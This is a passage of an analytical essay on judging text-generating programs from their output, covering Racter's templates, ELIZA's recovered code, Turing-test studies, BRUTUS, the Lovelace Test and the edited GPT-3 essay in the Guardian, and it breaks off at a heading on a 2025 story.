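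The topic returns at the end of the passage as "Religion indeed!!" or "Music indeed!!", and an adjective in the middle usually depends on the topic. Imbecility is paired with "ignorant", knowledge with "fatuous", and music with "funky" both times. Other word choices don't carry over. One version has affairs that appear revolting and then "your affair", while another has ambiguities and then "your contract". The program apparently stores the topic and selects most of the other words anew.

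A shorter template shows more clearly how the words are organised. One output reads, "When a saint marries a sinner, their children are goodly foul." In others, the children of a genius and an imbecile are "cleverly ignorant", and those of a scholar and a dolt are "knowledgeably stupid". The adverb suits the first parent and the adjective suits the second, so each topic seems to have two opposed sides, with nouns and adjectives stored for both.

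The user often supplies the topic. After Walrus asked about music, three jokes in a row were about music. The program also turns the user's questions into statements and keeps them. It agreed that it likes to eat bananas, and later gave "I do like to eat bananas" as one of its reasons why cats sleep all day.

Some mistakes are as informative as the repeats. In one story frame, somebody calls an animal enthralling and then says it is frightening to have one in a vehicle. The animal is a fox the first time and an eagle the third. The second time, the text reads "The Marcella is captivating!" and then "a Marcella in a car is scary", and Marcella is the name of a character in the next sentence. Most likely, the name got into the variable meant for the animal, and the program printed it. The *Wall Street Journal* credited the sorting of words into classes with keeping Racter's sentences sensible.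 So that sorting helped when the program picked a word from a list, but the program didn't check the word again when putting it into the sentence.

The transcripts suggest that Racter does apply rules of grammar. In all three versions of that story, it uses the correct pronoun, "he" or "she", for the last character, which supports Chamberlain's claim that it keeps track of gender. It also produces "idioticness" and "supermans", apparently by applying a rule for endings to words that nobody had marked as exceptions.

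### Counting templates from repetition

Suppose a program has N templates and picks among them at random, all equally often. Any two passages then have a 1 in N chance of sharing a template. Among n passages there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs, r, is n(n−1)/(2N). Turned round, this gives an estimate of the number of templates:

N ≈ n(n−1)/(2r)

The sum works for any text generator, language models included, provided that somebody can decide which passages match.

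Racter's jokes are easy to find because the program announces them with phrases such as "This'll break you up!" or "Do you know this one?" The two sessions contain 35 jokes in ten frames, not counting Racter's gossip about famous people, which has a different structure.

| Joke frame, by its most recognisable words | Uses | Matching pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| "if religion is enthrallingly…" | 6 | 15 |
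| "This gullible awareness of belief…" | 6 | 15 |
| "how are hounds like children?" | 5 | 10 |
| "Computing! Computing!" | 4 | 6 |
| "I sing that hated affairs are love" | 3 | 3 |
| "craziness is bonkers" | 3 | 3 |
| "Arrange for a fortunate dissertation" | 3 | 3 |
| "if the mansion of a programmed scientist…" | 2 | 1 |
| "a revolting cosmologist who was in pain" | 2 | 1 |
| "Correct computing and living flesh…" | 1 | 0 |
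| Total | 35 | 57 |

With n = 35 and r = 57, the estimate is 35 × 34 / 114, or about 10.4, very close to the ten frames that appear. Ten equally used frames would produce 59.5 matches on average, close to the observed 57, so there is no sign in the counts that the program uses some jokes much more often than others.

If Racter used some templates more often than others, the estimate would be too low. The chance that two passages match is the sum of the squares of the templates' shares of the output, and that sum is smallest when the shares are equal. If one of ten templates produces half the output and the other nine split the rest evenly, two passages match with probability 0.25 + 9 × (1/18)², about 0.28, and the formula gives 3.6 templates instead of ten. Templates that the program hardly ever uses add almost nothing to r, so the formula really estimates the number of templates in regular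 use. A joke that came up once in a thousand would probably not have reached Walrus.

For the stories, the formula overestimates instead. There are fifteen stories with nine matching pairs, so it gives 15 × 14 / 18, or about 11.7 templates, but lining the stories up shows only seven. The templates also come in a fixed order: the first seven stories each use a different one, the next seven repeat them in the same order, and the fifteenth starts the series again. If the program picked from seven templates at random, the chance of this pattern would be about one in a billion, so it must be working through a list.

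A program that rotates its templates avoids early repeats, so the formula overestimates its variety. The first day's transcript alone has seven stories and no matches, so the formula would give no finite answer. Rotation is also an easy way to make a small stock look larger. If the program chose at random from seven stories, a user would probably see a repeat by the fourth.

In both rounds, the program asks the user who the story should be about before the third, fourth and seventh stories, but not before the other four. The question is apparently part of the story's template, because those three have a slot for a hero chosen by the user, such as Mr. Natural or Rick the Brick.

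Racter also rotates its sayings, the remarks it introduces with "Concerning that issue", "That reminds me" or "Let me tell you something about". The transcripts contain 25 of them, in a repeating cycle of 13 places, one of which holds only some throat-clearing and a sneeze. The first session ended after the ninth saying and the second began with the tenth, so the program must have saved its place overnight. With 12 matching pairs, the formula gives an estimate of 25 templates, nearly double the true length of the cycle.

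Thirty templates account for 75 passages. Two transcripts from one user are too small a sample to show every word in the lists or every reply the program could make. They are better evidence about the stories, because the program reached the end of its list of seven and started again. An eighth story would need some special condition to make it appear.

### Long frames and small blocks

The home version of Racter made its stories by swapping words inside "large-scale preestablished constructs", although Chamberlain denied that the program merely did this. In one story, a character visits another, quarrels about food, and realises something about a vegetable before the host kills a passing scientist. The story is about 140 words long and has the same plot on both days. The murder was part of the template, and the program chose whether the victim was a theoretician or a cosmologist and whether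 the host "assassinated" or "slaughtered" him.

The longest fixed stretch is 64 words, shared by three versions of a saying. One version opens with the claim that all religious ignoramuses are really unbelieving scholars. In the version from the second day, honest rock-stars are really "political supermans", and in the one in Mindscape's booklet, gung-ho weirdos are bored lovers. The 64 words that follow are the same in all three, and include a Slovenian proverb and an apology that invokes Dr. Johnson. The released program therefore stored at least one piece of text that was 64 words or longer.

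The gossip is better evidence for his side. Eight passages give news about a famous person. In one, Rockefeller "had wanted to hoard while viscerality was rampant", until Keats gouged out his eyes. In another, Beethoven "had composed much", so Marie Antoinette threw tapeworm eggs at him. The program seems to have a small record for each person, containing a suitable verb and noun, since Rockefeller hoards and is a plutocrat while Beethoven composes and is a musician.

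The sentences around these details vary in structure as well as vocabulary. Each item begins with one of four kinds of opening and one of several kinds of outrage, followed by an expression of dismay ("Poor Rockefeller!" or "Isn't that just awful?") and a remark about what one can expect of plutocrats or musicians. No two of the eight items use the same combination. Four openings, three expressions of dismay and three closing remarks would give 36 combinations, not counting the different outrages or the words that fill the slots.

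This is fairly close to building paragraphs out of smaller blocks, although the blocks are clauses that a person wrote. The home version therefore also used both methods, so a reader who finds one of them in a piece of Racter's output learns little about how the program made the next piece.

### The engine and its data files

*INRAC* (Kennedy, 2018) provides good evidence that the released program was a general engine that worked from separate files. Kennedy set out to reverse-engineer the INRAC language, which he found hard to get information about, and wrote a new engine for it in Perl. To run Racter on this engine, a user obtains Racter's data files, whose names end in .RAC, and puts them in a folder before starting the program. The engine can therefore be replaced, while the files contain what is specific to Racter.

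The instructions in such files, which Chamberlain calls "syntax directives" in the book and "hierarchic directives" in his essay, tell the program how to put the listed words together. From this and the transcripts, we can roughly reconstruct how Racter produced a "Music indeed!!" passage. The engine finds a word in the user's line that belongs to one of its topics, and stores the topic. A directive then calls for a joke, and the engine uses a random number to select one of the ten frames. It prints the frame's fixed words and fills each slot with either a word from the list named there or one it has stored, adjusting articles, plurals and verb endings as it goes. For a story or a saying, the engine uses a saved position in a list instead of a random number.

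The details of that sequence are inferred, but anyone with the .RAC files could check them. The files should contain the frames that a reader of the transcripts has to guess, including any that never came up in Walrus's two sessions. Henrickson notes that versions of Racter also run in free online emulators, so anyone with the time could collect a larger sample of output.

If the book came from the same kind of engine, comparing it with the home version's output could help show how much their files had in common.

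### The home version beside the book

The home version's transcripts resemble the book on almost every page, though people sometimes say that it produces nothing like the book. Apart from those the user named, ten regular characters appear in the Amiga stories, and eight of them are also in the book: Benton, Bill, Diane, Helene, Joan, Marcella, Paul and Sarah. Only Mr. Toad and Ms. Otter are new. Both texts are full of crows, jackals, lettuce, steak and excitable scientists, and both contain the interruptions "Queer stuff", "This is peculiar" and "Do you follow me?"

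For such comparisons, UbuWeb's *Racter* is a convenient online text of the book, but it needs checking against the printed pages. It renames "Soft Ions" as "Soft Icons" and drops part of a sentence about garbage in a boudoir. These parallels are in the printed book as well:

| In the book | On the Amiga |
|---|---|
| "to recognize his apartment is not to recognize him" | "to watch a lettuce is not to glimpse it" |
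| "arrange for some captivating essay" | "Prepare for a captivating essay or story" |
| "lead John's stories from electrons and galactic systems to otters and cougars" | "steer my story from Racter to protons and neutrons" |
| "Well chanted, Joan." | "Well cried", said of Ms. Otter's hawk and Paul's hound |
| cosmologists "singing to some other cosmologists" | "scientists hummed to other scientists" |

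The first three examples from the book appear in "Soft Ions", which *Omni* published in 1981. If the book reprinted the story unchanged, Chamberlain and Etter had been using those patterns for at least five years by the time of Walrus's Amiga session.

The program may have stored the shared sentences as movable forms and inserted them into many different pieces, as Chamberlain's account suggests, or Chamberlain may have written turns of phrase he liked into several templates. On the Amiga, the remark about watching a lettuce appears only in the story of the quarrel over food, and at the same point both times, as if it were part of that story's frame. This favours the second explanation for that sentence, although the makers could have taken a movable form from the larger program and fixed it in place for the smaller one.

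None of the seven story frames or ten joke frames appears in full in the book. The overlap is limited to words, phrases and sentence patterns.

The transcripts give even less support to the opposite claim, that the home version could have produced the whole book. Walrus asked for stories several times and each time got the next one on the list, none longer than about 160 words. "Soft Ions" has more than 2,000. The program had already gone through the list twice, so more requests would probably have produced the same stories again.

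The transcripts also contain no poems, limericks, play scripts or long essays on a single subject. This is weaker evidence, because Walrus never asked for any, and a rarely used limerick routine might not have run in either session. But if the program it sold could write verse, Mindscape would probably have said so in its booklet, where it promises conversation on nearly any subject.

The book contains eighteen limericks, each numbered and labelled a "Work of stupefying genius". The book prints them out of order, but their numbers run from 1 to 18 without a gap. If the program did the numbering, Chamberlain seems to have printed a complete run rather than a selection from one. He could still have picked the best of several runs, or added the numbers himself.

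These verses are the worst things in the book, as one would expect of unselected output, and their templates are easy to identify. The second line has two forms, "Had [things] which could not [verb]" and "Whose [thing] [adverb] would [verb]", and each occurs nine times. The program ends the lines with words from rhyming groups, such as pig, jig and prig, or cod, nod and clod. So Chamberlain and Etter had a routine that assembled verse from interchangeable lines, and nothing like it appears in the Amiga sessions.

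At the other extreme is the book's last piece, which begins "I was thinking as you entered the room just now". It has no conic sections or yodeling. Its sentences run on through several clauses, and it keeps up a tone of weary menace for a whole paragraph. In UbuWeb's text, it includes the phrase "hoards of screaming commissioners", with the same misspelling of "horde" as in three other places in the book. The misspelling could come from a word list or from Chamberlain. Nothing that Racter printed for Walrus comes close to this piece, apart from the stored apology with the Slovenian proverb.

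## ELIZA, BRUTUS and a 2016 prize entry: programs with published workings

Racter's makers left no full account of how it worked. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) gave a full account of a conversation program he had built at MIT, to make readers less impressed by it. He wrote that programs dazzle people until somebody explains them plainly. Then the "magic crumbles away", and the observer decides that he could have written the program himself. Weizenbaum thought that few programs needed explaining more than his own, since some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human.

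ELIZA was a general engine that worked from separate files called scripts, much as Racter's engine seems to have done. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has some purpose.

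### One exchange, step by step

Weizenbaum printed a sample conversation and the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can work out the replies by hand. In the conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me," which the program handles in three steps.

1. It reads the words from left to right and looks each one up in its list of keywords. "My" is a keyword, and the script also has the program change it to "your". "Me" becomes "you". The line is now YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU.
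2. It tries the decomposition rules listed under "my", in order. The first is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY stands for any word that the script tags as a family member. The rule fits, and it splits the line into five parts: nothing, YOUR, nothing, MOTHER, and TAKES CARE OF YOU.
3. It takes one of the reassembly rules that belong to that decomposition rule, here WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, and puts the fifth part where the number is. It prints WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU.

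A reassembly rule is therefore a template with a slot for the user's own words. All the program has on mothers is the tag.

Readers can check the rest of the conversation in the same way. The script has four reassembly rules for family members. The first produces a request to hear more about the family, the second a question about who else in it does whatever the user has just mentioned, the third only the words "your father" or "your mother", and the fourth a question about what else comes to mind. The program uses the rules in order and repeats one only after using them all, as Racter did with its stories. Five of the user's lines in the sample conversation mention a parent, and four of them get the four replies in the script's order. The exception is "You are like my father in some ways". The program uses the highest-ranked keyword in a line, and "like" has a rank of 10 while "my" has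 a rank of 2, so the reply is a question about the resemblance instead.

The cleverest-looking reply comes at the end, when the user types only "Bullies" and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, which she had mentioned twelve lines earlier. "Bullies" contains no keyword. But whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a line, the program also saves a reworded copy of that line, and when a later line has no keyword, it can print the oldest saved copy. A reader who didn't know this might well think that the program had connected the bullies with the boyfriend.

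The sample conversation contains evidence of a rule that Weizenbaum left out of his description. The user tells the program that it is "not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice that". Weizenbaum mentions only commas and full stops as cutting a line short. By his description, the program should have replied WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT, but the printed reply stops at AGGRESSIVE. Either Weizenbaum edited the reply or the program treated "but" as punctuation. In 1966 nobody outside MIT could have told which, because he had published the method and the script but not the engine's source code.

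### Finding the code and running it

Weizenbaum's published description of ELIZA was good enough for other people to build copies. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the technology firm BBN, read the article and wrote a version in Lisp, which spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobby magazine printed a version in BASIC by Jeff Shrager, and hundreds of others followed. The copies were so successful that for about fifty years many people believed Weizenbaum had written the original in Lisp, although he had used a now obscure language called MAD-SLIP.

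The original ELIZA code turned up in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT in 2021. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, describes how he and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of it, with a DOCTOR script attached, in the first folder of a set labelled "Computer Conversations". The main program is about 230 lines long. Weizenbaum's estate allowed them to put the code in the public domain.

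The code treats "but" exactly like a comma or a full stop, which settles the question of the missing rule. Weizenbaum had written vaguely that the program uses saved remarks when a counter is in a certain state. In the code, the counter cycles from 1 to 4, and the program brings up an old remark only at 4. If the counter starts at 1 and advances with each new line before the program checks it, it is at 4 when the user types "Bullies", the fifteenth line.

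*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got the code in the printout running in December 2024 on an emulator of the IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used. Until then, the printout might have been of a version that didn't work. The team typed in by hand most of the roughly 2,600 lines of ELIZA and its supporting code, wrote replacements for a few missing functions, and traced one crash to a single wrong character. They estimate that 96 percent of the running code is exactly what was in the archive.

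They then gave it the user's half of the 1966 conversation, with the published script, and it produced the published replies in all but two places. The program couldn't process "I'm depressed", so they had to type "I am depressed". When told that it was like the user's father, it printed "= DIT", a bare cross-reference from the script, instead of a question. Both failures occurred because the archive copy, which is probably a slightly earlier version, lacks several features that Weizenbaum describes.

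Even ELIZA, then, has a small gap between the claimed system and the one people can run. The gap goes in both directions, since the archive copy also has a complete teaching mode that Weizenbaum barely mentions, although it is the reason he named the program after the flower girl in *Pygmalion*. This mode has seven commands for changing the script during a conversation. But because Weizenbaum had published so much, Lane and colleagues could list the differences and say which replies each one affects, whereas nobody can say how large the gap is for Racter.

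Running the program also shows how it handles input that wasn't chosen to suit it. It responds to "your spoon is too big" with WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. It crashes if the user types a number such as 999, because the supporting code treats the number as a memory address. Lane and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found that bug just by reading the code.

The 1966 conversation is thus a fair record of what ELIZA could print, but a poor sample of its usual conversations. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed it for the article, or heavily cleaned up a real one. Readers can use the script to confirm the program's replies, but not to learn who typed the other lines or how many attempts the conversation took.

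Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reports that researchers found better samples in the archive of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. These were printouts of real conversations from experiments at a psychiatric laboratory in Boston in the 1960s. The archive also held the script used in those experiments, which recreated the conversations exactly. An exact match is about the strongest evidence of provenance possible, and Racter's book would need the same test.

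### ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests

Few people would now think ELIZA's mechanism sophisticated, so the program is useful for testing how well people judge a mechanism from conversation. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have used it this way in a series of Turing tests. Their version is a modern imitation of Weizenbaum's program, written in Python and using the DOCTOR script.

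Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran the test on a public website. A judge chatted for up to five minutes with either a person or a program, then decided which it was. The programs were ELIZA and two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given dozens of different prompts (written instructions for how a model should behave). After exclusions, there were 4,730 games. Judges took ELIZA for a person in 22 percent of its games, GPT-3.5 with its best prompt in 20 percent, and GPT-4 in 6 to 50 percent, depending on the prompt. They judged real people to be human in 66 percent of games.

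The second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised experiment with hypotheses registered in advance. Judges again talked to one partner for five minutes, and Jones, Rathi and colleagues then repeated the test on students with a newer model, GPT-4o. ELIZA scored 22 percent once more.

In the latest study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge talk to a person and a program at the same time and pick the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Another 205 people then played 396 games of fifteen minutes. Some models were told only to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

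| Experiment | ELIZA | Language models | Real people |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2023, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5: 5–20%; GPT-4: 6–50% | 66% |
| 2025, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2025, repeated with students | not tested | GPT-4o: 77% | 71% |
| 2026, two partners, bare prompt | 23% | GPT-4o: 21%; GPT-4.5: 36%; Llama 3.1: 38% | the remainder |
| 2026, two partners, persona | as above | Llama 3.1: 56%; GPT-4.5: 73% | the remainder |
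| 2026, fifteen minutes, persona | 17% | Llama 3.1: 56%; GPT-5: 59% | the remainder |

The GPT-3.5 figure for the second study comes from The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes Turing test*. The percentages in the upper and lower halves of the table measure slightly different things. A judge with one partner per round can call every partner human, or none of them, while a judge with two has to reject one. In the two-partner format, a program that nobody could tell from a person would therefore score 50 percent.

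The first study shows only that ELIZA did about as well as GPT-3.5 with the prompts tested. ELIZA's lead of two percentage points over the best GPT-3.5 prompt is often described as a win, but it isn't evidence of a real difference, since ELIZA had played 171 games and that prompt only 79. Among judges playing their first game, the order was reversed, with ELIZA at 15 percent and the same prompt at 26, though those samples are even smaller.

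The tie with GPT-4o in 2026 is better supported, because the two programs played 133 and 125 games in the same experiment. Jones and Bergen also found no significant difference between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt in either group of participants, but I put less weight on that result.

Pooling the two groups gives 36 percent for GPT-4.5 and 23 percent for ELIZA. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time according to a simple test, though the test does not account for each participant having judged several games.

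Two comparisons in the 2026 study show that the score depends only loosely on how a program works. ELIZA and GPT-4o work in almost entirely different ways, yet judges picked them over a real person equally often. Adding a persona paragraph about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 percent, though the model was the same. GPT-3.5's rise from at most 20 percent to 50 percent between the first two studies probably has a similar explanation, since the prompts and participants had changed. OpenAI might also have changed the model without changing its name, which people with only black-box access can't rule out.

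The judges' reasons are more revealing than the scores. Some who took ELIZA for a person in the first study thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. In 2026 one judge wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges were right that ELIZA is not a language model, and it lacks the wordiness and eagerness to help that they had learned to expect from one. But they wrongly assumed that anything other than a language model had to be a person. Anyone who infers a mechanism from output can make this kind of mistake by leaving out a possible explanation. A reader who asks whether a person or a computer wrote Racter's book leaves out the most likely answer, which is that both did.

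The test still has some use. Judges told ELIZA from a person 77 percent of the time in five minutes and 83 percent in fifteen, so conversation does give some evidence of whether the other party is a person or a program. Released systems can also disappear quickly. By the time of the longer experiment, ELIZA was still available, but OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 and Jones and Bergen had to use GPT-5 instead.

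### BRUTUS and the Lovelace Test

BRUTUS, a program that writes very short stories about betrayal, produced much better prose than ELIZA. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, and David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, documented it in their 2000 book, *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*. In BRUTUS's best-known story, a student called Dave Striver needs Professor Hart's signature to pass his dissertation defence. Hart has read the thesis, praised it and promised to sign. At the defence, the other examiners sign and slide the thesis over to Hart, who sits motionless. Afterwards he is alone in his office, saddened by Dave's failure and trying to think of ways to help him.

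A reader with only that page might credit the program with much insight into academics. Bringsjord and Ferrucci explain how the program produced the page. They first wrote a definition of betrayal in formal logic. In a simple version, one person betrays another if the victim wants something to happen, and the betrayer knows this and agrees that it should happen but intends that it should not, while believing that the victim trusts him to bring it about. The program searches its stored facts about universities for characters and events that fit the definition. It then works out a plot by having the characters pursue their goals according to rules, arranges the result with a story grammar (rules for what sort of paragraph and sentence comes next), and chooses the words. People had prepared the vocabulary for literary effect, linking universities with pleasant things like ivy and old brick.

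BRUTUS does more than fill slots, because the betrayal has to satisfy a definition before it can become a story. But much of what makes the story worth reading was in place before the program ran. Bringsjord and Ferrucci were open about this and did not regard BRUTUS as creative, although the story by itself would have suggested that it was. Their book supports the narrower claim that a program can build a plot around a formal account of betrayal.

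The following year, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a test based on the same idea in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complain that the Turing Test has encouraged programmers to trick people with shallow manipulation of symbols. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. A system passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain. The output must not be a fluke, such as the result of a hardware fault, and the system must be able to repeat the process that led to it. Someone else with the designers' knowledge and resources may stand in for them. BRUTUS and ELIZA both fail because their designers can explain what they produce.

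The test gives sensible results for programs like these two, but only because their makers published so much about how they work. Outsiders can't apply it to an unpublished program because they don't know what its designers know. They have to take the designers' word, and the designers may have reasons to sound more or less baffled than they are.

Designers may also be unable to explain a program's output because they kept poor records. In a 1962 article that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum joked that the programs with "the highest IQ's" were those whose authors had lost track of them, for instance through poor documentation. Racter comes close to fitting the joke, since its makers never took it apart to analyse it. If they could not have explained how it produced a given paragraph, that would be evidence of poor record-keeping and very little evidence of creativity. The test's reference to the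 designers' resources partly guards against this problem, because a patient programmer with the code could presumably have traced the paragraph, but the code is now lost and nobody can try.

Language models cause the opposite problem. Their developers have the code, the weights and usually plenty of money, but often can't explain why a model wrote one sentence and not another. Given the weights, the prompt and the random numbers, they can recompute every step that led to the sentence, but most people wouldn't call billions of multiplications an explanation. If recomputing is enough, no program running on an ordinary computer can pass the test. If the designers have to give reasons a person could follow, a language model may pass with a dull sentence or a plain mistake, as long as nobody can explain why the model wrote it.

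The result would also depend on when the test is run. If researchers found a way to trace how a model chooses its rhymes, a poem that passed last year would fail this year, though neither the poem nor the model had changed. The test measures what the designers know about the system, which is worth measuring but differs from originality.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who proposed a successor, objected that the original test lacks clear and measurable parameters, according to Research & Development World. In his version, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator asks for a piece of work that meets stated constraints and checks whether the system delivers it. This test is much easier to carry out, and an outsider can run it. But it doesn't consider how the system produced the work, so it doesn't help with a program like Racter, whose mechanism is in dispute.

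### TALE-SPIN and the Hoshi Shinichi prize

Publishing a program's workings doesn't guarantee that people quote its output faithfully. James Meehan described TALE-SPIN, which generates animal fables, in his 1976 doctoral thesis, and a small version of the code appeared in a textbook a few years later. The program gives its animals goals such as finding food and works out what they do to reach those goals, and a separate part puts the events into English. People who quoted the fables reworded them, so the neat, deadpan wording of the one in which gravity drowns is partly theirs.

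The published workings show that the drowning was genuine, since it follows from the program's rules, but checking the wording requires the original printout. Readers can therefore use the popular versions, with some care, to judge TALE-SPIN's plots, but not its style.

In March 2016, news outlets around the world reported that a short novel by a Japanese program, *The Day a Computer Writes a Novel*, had got through the first round of a literary competition. In the story, idle computers take up writing and lose interest in working for humans. The competition, the Hoshi Shinichi prize, is named after a writer of very short science fiction and accepts entries from machines as well as people. It received about 1,450 entries that year, eleven of them made at least partly by programs. One outlet ran a headline saying the program almost won, although the first round was only one of four.

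Some of the same reports mentioned that people had planned the story and supplied words and sentences, but the headlines seldom did. Satoshi Sato of Nagoya University, who built the text generator, explained the division of labour in *A Challenge to the Third Hoshi Shinichi Award*, a paper for a workshop later in 2016. People devised the plot and structure and wrote the material for the sentences. The program chose among the alternatives it had been given, kept its choices consistent, and put the text together. The story suits this method because it has three parallel parts. In each, a computer produces a "novel" that is really a series of numbers, so the same frame can be used three times with different contents.

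Sato's paper is consistent with the modest version of the claim. A program did generate the text that the team submitted, and the text was good enough for a first round of screening. But the screeners can't have found merit in a machine's plotting, because Sato and his colleagues devised the plot. The first-round result doesn't distinguish the program's contribution from the team's, and readers of *The Policeman's Beard* can't separate the human and machine contributions to that book either.

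The most probable account of Racter's longer pieces is close to the arrangement Sato describes. Sato disclosed his arrangement himself in the year of the competition, and the disclosure doesn't seem to have harmed the project.

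## Stories and essays presented as the work of language models

On 8 September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper credited it to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that summer. Like Sato, the newspaper explained what people had contributed, but its explanation, in a note below the essay, contradicted the headline.

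### The Guardian's GPT-3 essay

The editors gave their prompt in the note. It asked for an op-ed of around 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and they had written an introduction for GPT-3 to continue. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran the prompt eight times because GPT-3's output was uneven in quality. Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor of the newspaper's US edition, then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking, according to Tobitt's *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (2020).

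The published essay is a little over 1,100 words long. TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* (2020) puts the eight drafts at about 4,000 words in total, so readers saw roughly a quarter of the output. The editors wrote that they had cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order in places, and that this took less time than editing many human op-eds. They published neither the drafts nor a list of their changes, which was the main complaint of The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020).

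Some of the essay comes from the introduction that people wrote for the prompt, not from GPT-3. This includes Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and the assurance that "Artificial intelligence will not destroy humans", which both appear near the start, in the passage that Smith quotes in *California Magazine*.

Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said he would have liked to see the eight drafts. Charlie Beckett, who runs a project on AI and journalism at the London School of Economics, said the same, although he thought the essay was a reasonable piece of journalism. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the drafts varied so much in style and argument that she wanted to show the whole range. She said that publishing all eight would have been too much, and that newspapers edit human writers in the same way.

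That last point is weak. The TechTalks writer had worked with many publications, and none had asked him for eight versions of an article so that it could print the best parts. Few people read a column to find out whether columnists can write, but many read this essay to find out what GPT-3 could do. Fontanella-Khan was more accurate when she called the essay representative of GPT-3's "best outputs".

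By a rough calculation, the editors' cutting and splicing could have supplied only a small part of the essay's information. If they divided the 4,000 words into eighty pieces of 50 words and kept 22, they had about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ possible selections. Their choice then supplied up to 65 bits, enough to specify about a dozen words of English, compared with 3 bits for picking one draft out of eight. An essay of 1,100 words has more than 6,000 characters, or over 6,000 bits at Shieber's rate of one bit per character.

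The fluent sentences must therefore have come from GPT-3, apart from those in the prompt. The editors may well have ordered the argument and cut any confused passages. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the project to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and crediting the spammers with *Hamlet*. In his joke, too, the spammers wrote the lines and someone else arranged them.

Readers who doubted the essay could judge GPT-3 in another way. OpenAI was already letting some outsiders use the model through an API, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern published poems, dialogues and parodies he had produced with it. The company kept the weights private, and in April 2025 its chief operating officer described a planned open model as "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But anyone with API access could run the *Guardian*'s prompt several hundred times and count the usable essays.

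### How selection changes the odds

Dewdney's e. e. cummings project is an early example of why that count matters. Of the large quantity of poetry the program produced, he could recall only one line, which Henrickson quotes: "The one bright star lit feebly this wick." If the program produced 10,000 lines, a number invented here for illustration, 0.01 percent of them were memorable. Someone who saw only that line would probably think quite well of the program.

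Suppose a fraction p of a generator's outputs are good, and somebody runs it n times independently. The chance that all n outputs are bad is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of getting at least one good output is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2 percent of outputs are good, the chance of getting at least one good output in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

| Share of outputs that are good | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
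|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table also shows why a published text is hard to interpret when nobody knows the number of attempts. Suppose readers want to know whether a model writes a good story 2 percent or 50 percent of the time. A good story from a single attempt is 25 times as likely at the higher rate. If somebody chose the story from eight attempts, the ratio falls to 6.7. With a hundred attempts it is about 1.15, so the story is almost no evidence of which rate is correct.

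Splicing helps the weaker model further. If half of a model's sentences are usable, independently of one another, it will produce ten usable sentences in a row only once in 1,024 tries. An editor who can join sentences from different places needs only about twenty sentences to collect ten usable ones. In practice sentences aren't independent, but splicing still gives a real advantage. The *Guardian*'s essay is therefore decent evidence about GPT-3's best passages but poor evidence about its ability to sustain an argument for 1,100 words, a task it was not given.

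Software can also do some of the choosing. Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* describes how a blogger wrote essays with a later version of GPT-3 set to "Best of: 18", which produces 18 continuations and returns the one to which the model gives the highest probability. He built each essay in five or six rounds, tidying the text and adding a key sentence each time. Six rounds select one of 18⁶, or about 34 million, possible paths, although the software produces only 108 continuations. The blogger published his settings and put his own words in bold, so his readers knew more about how his essays were made than the *Guardian*'s readers knew about the essay they read.

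### OpenAI's 2025 short story

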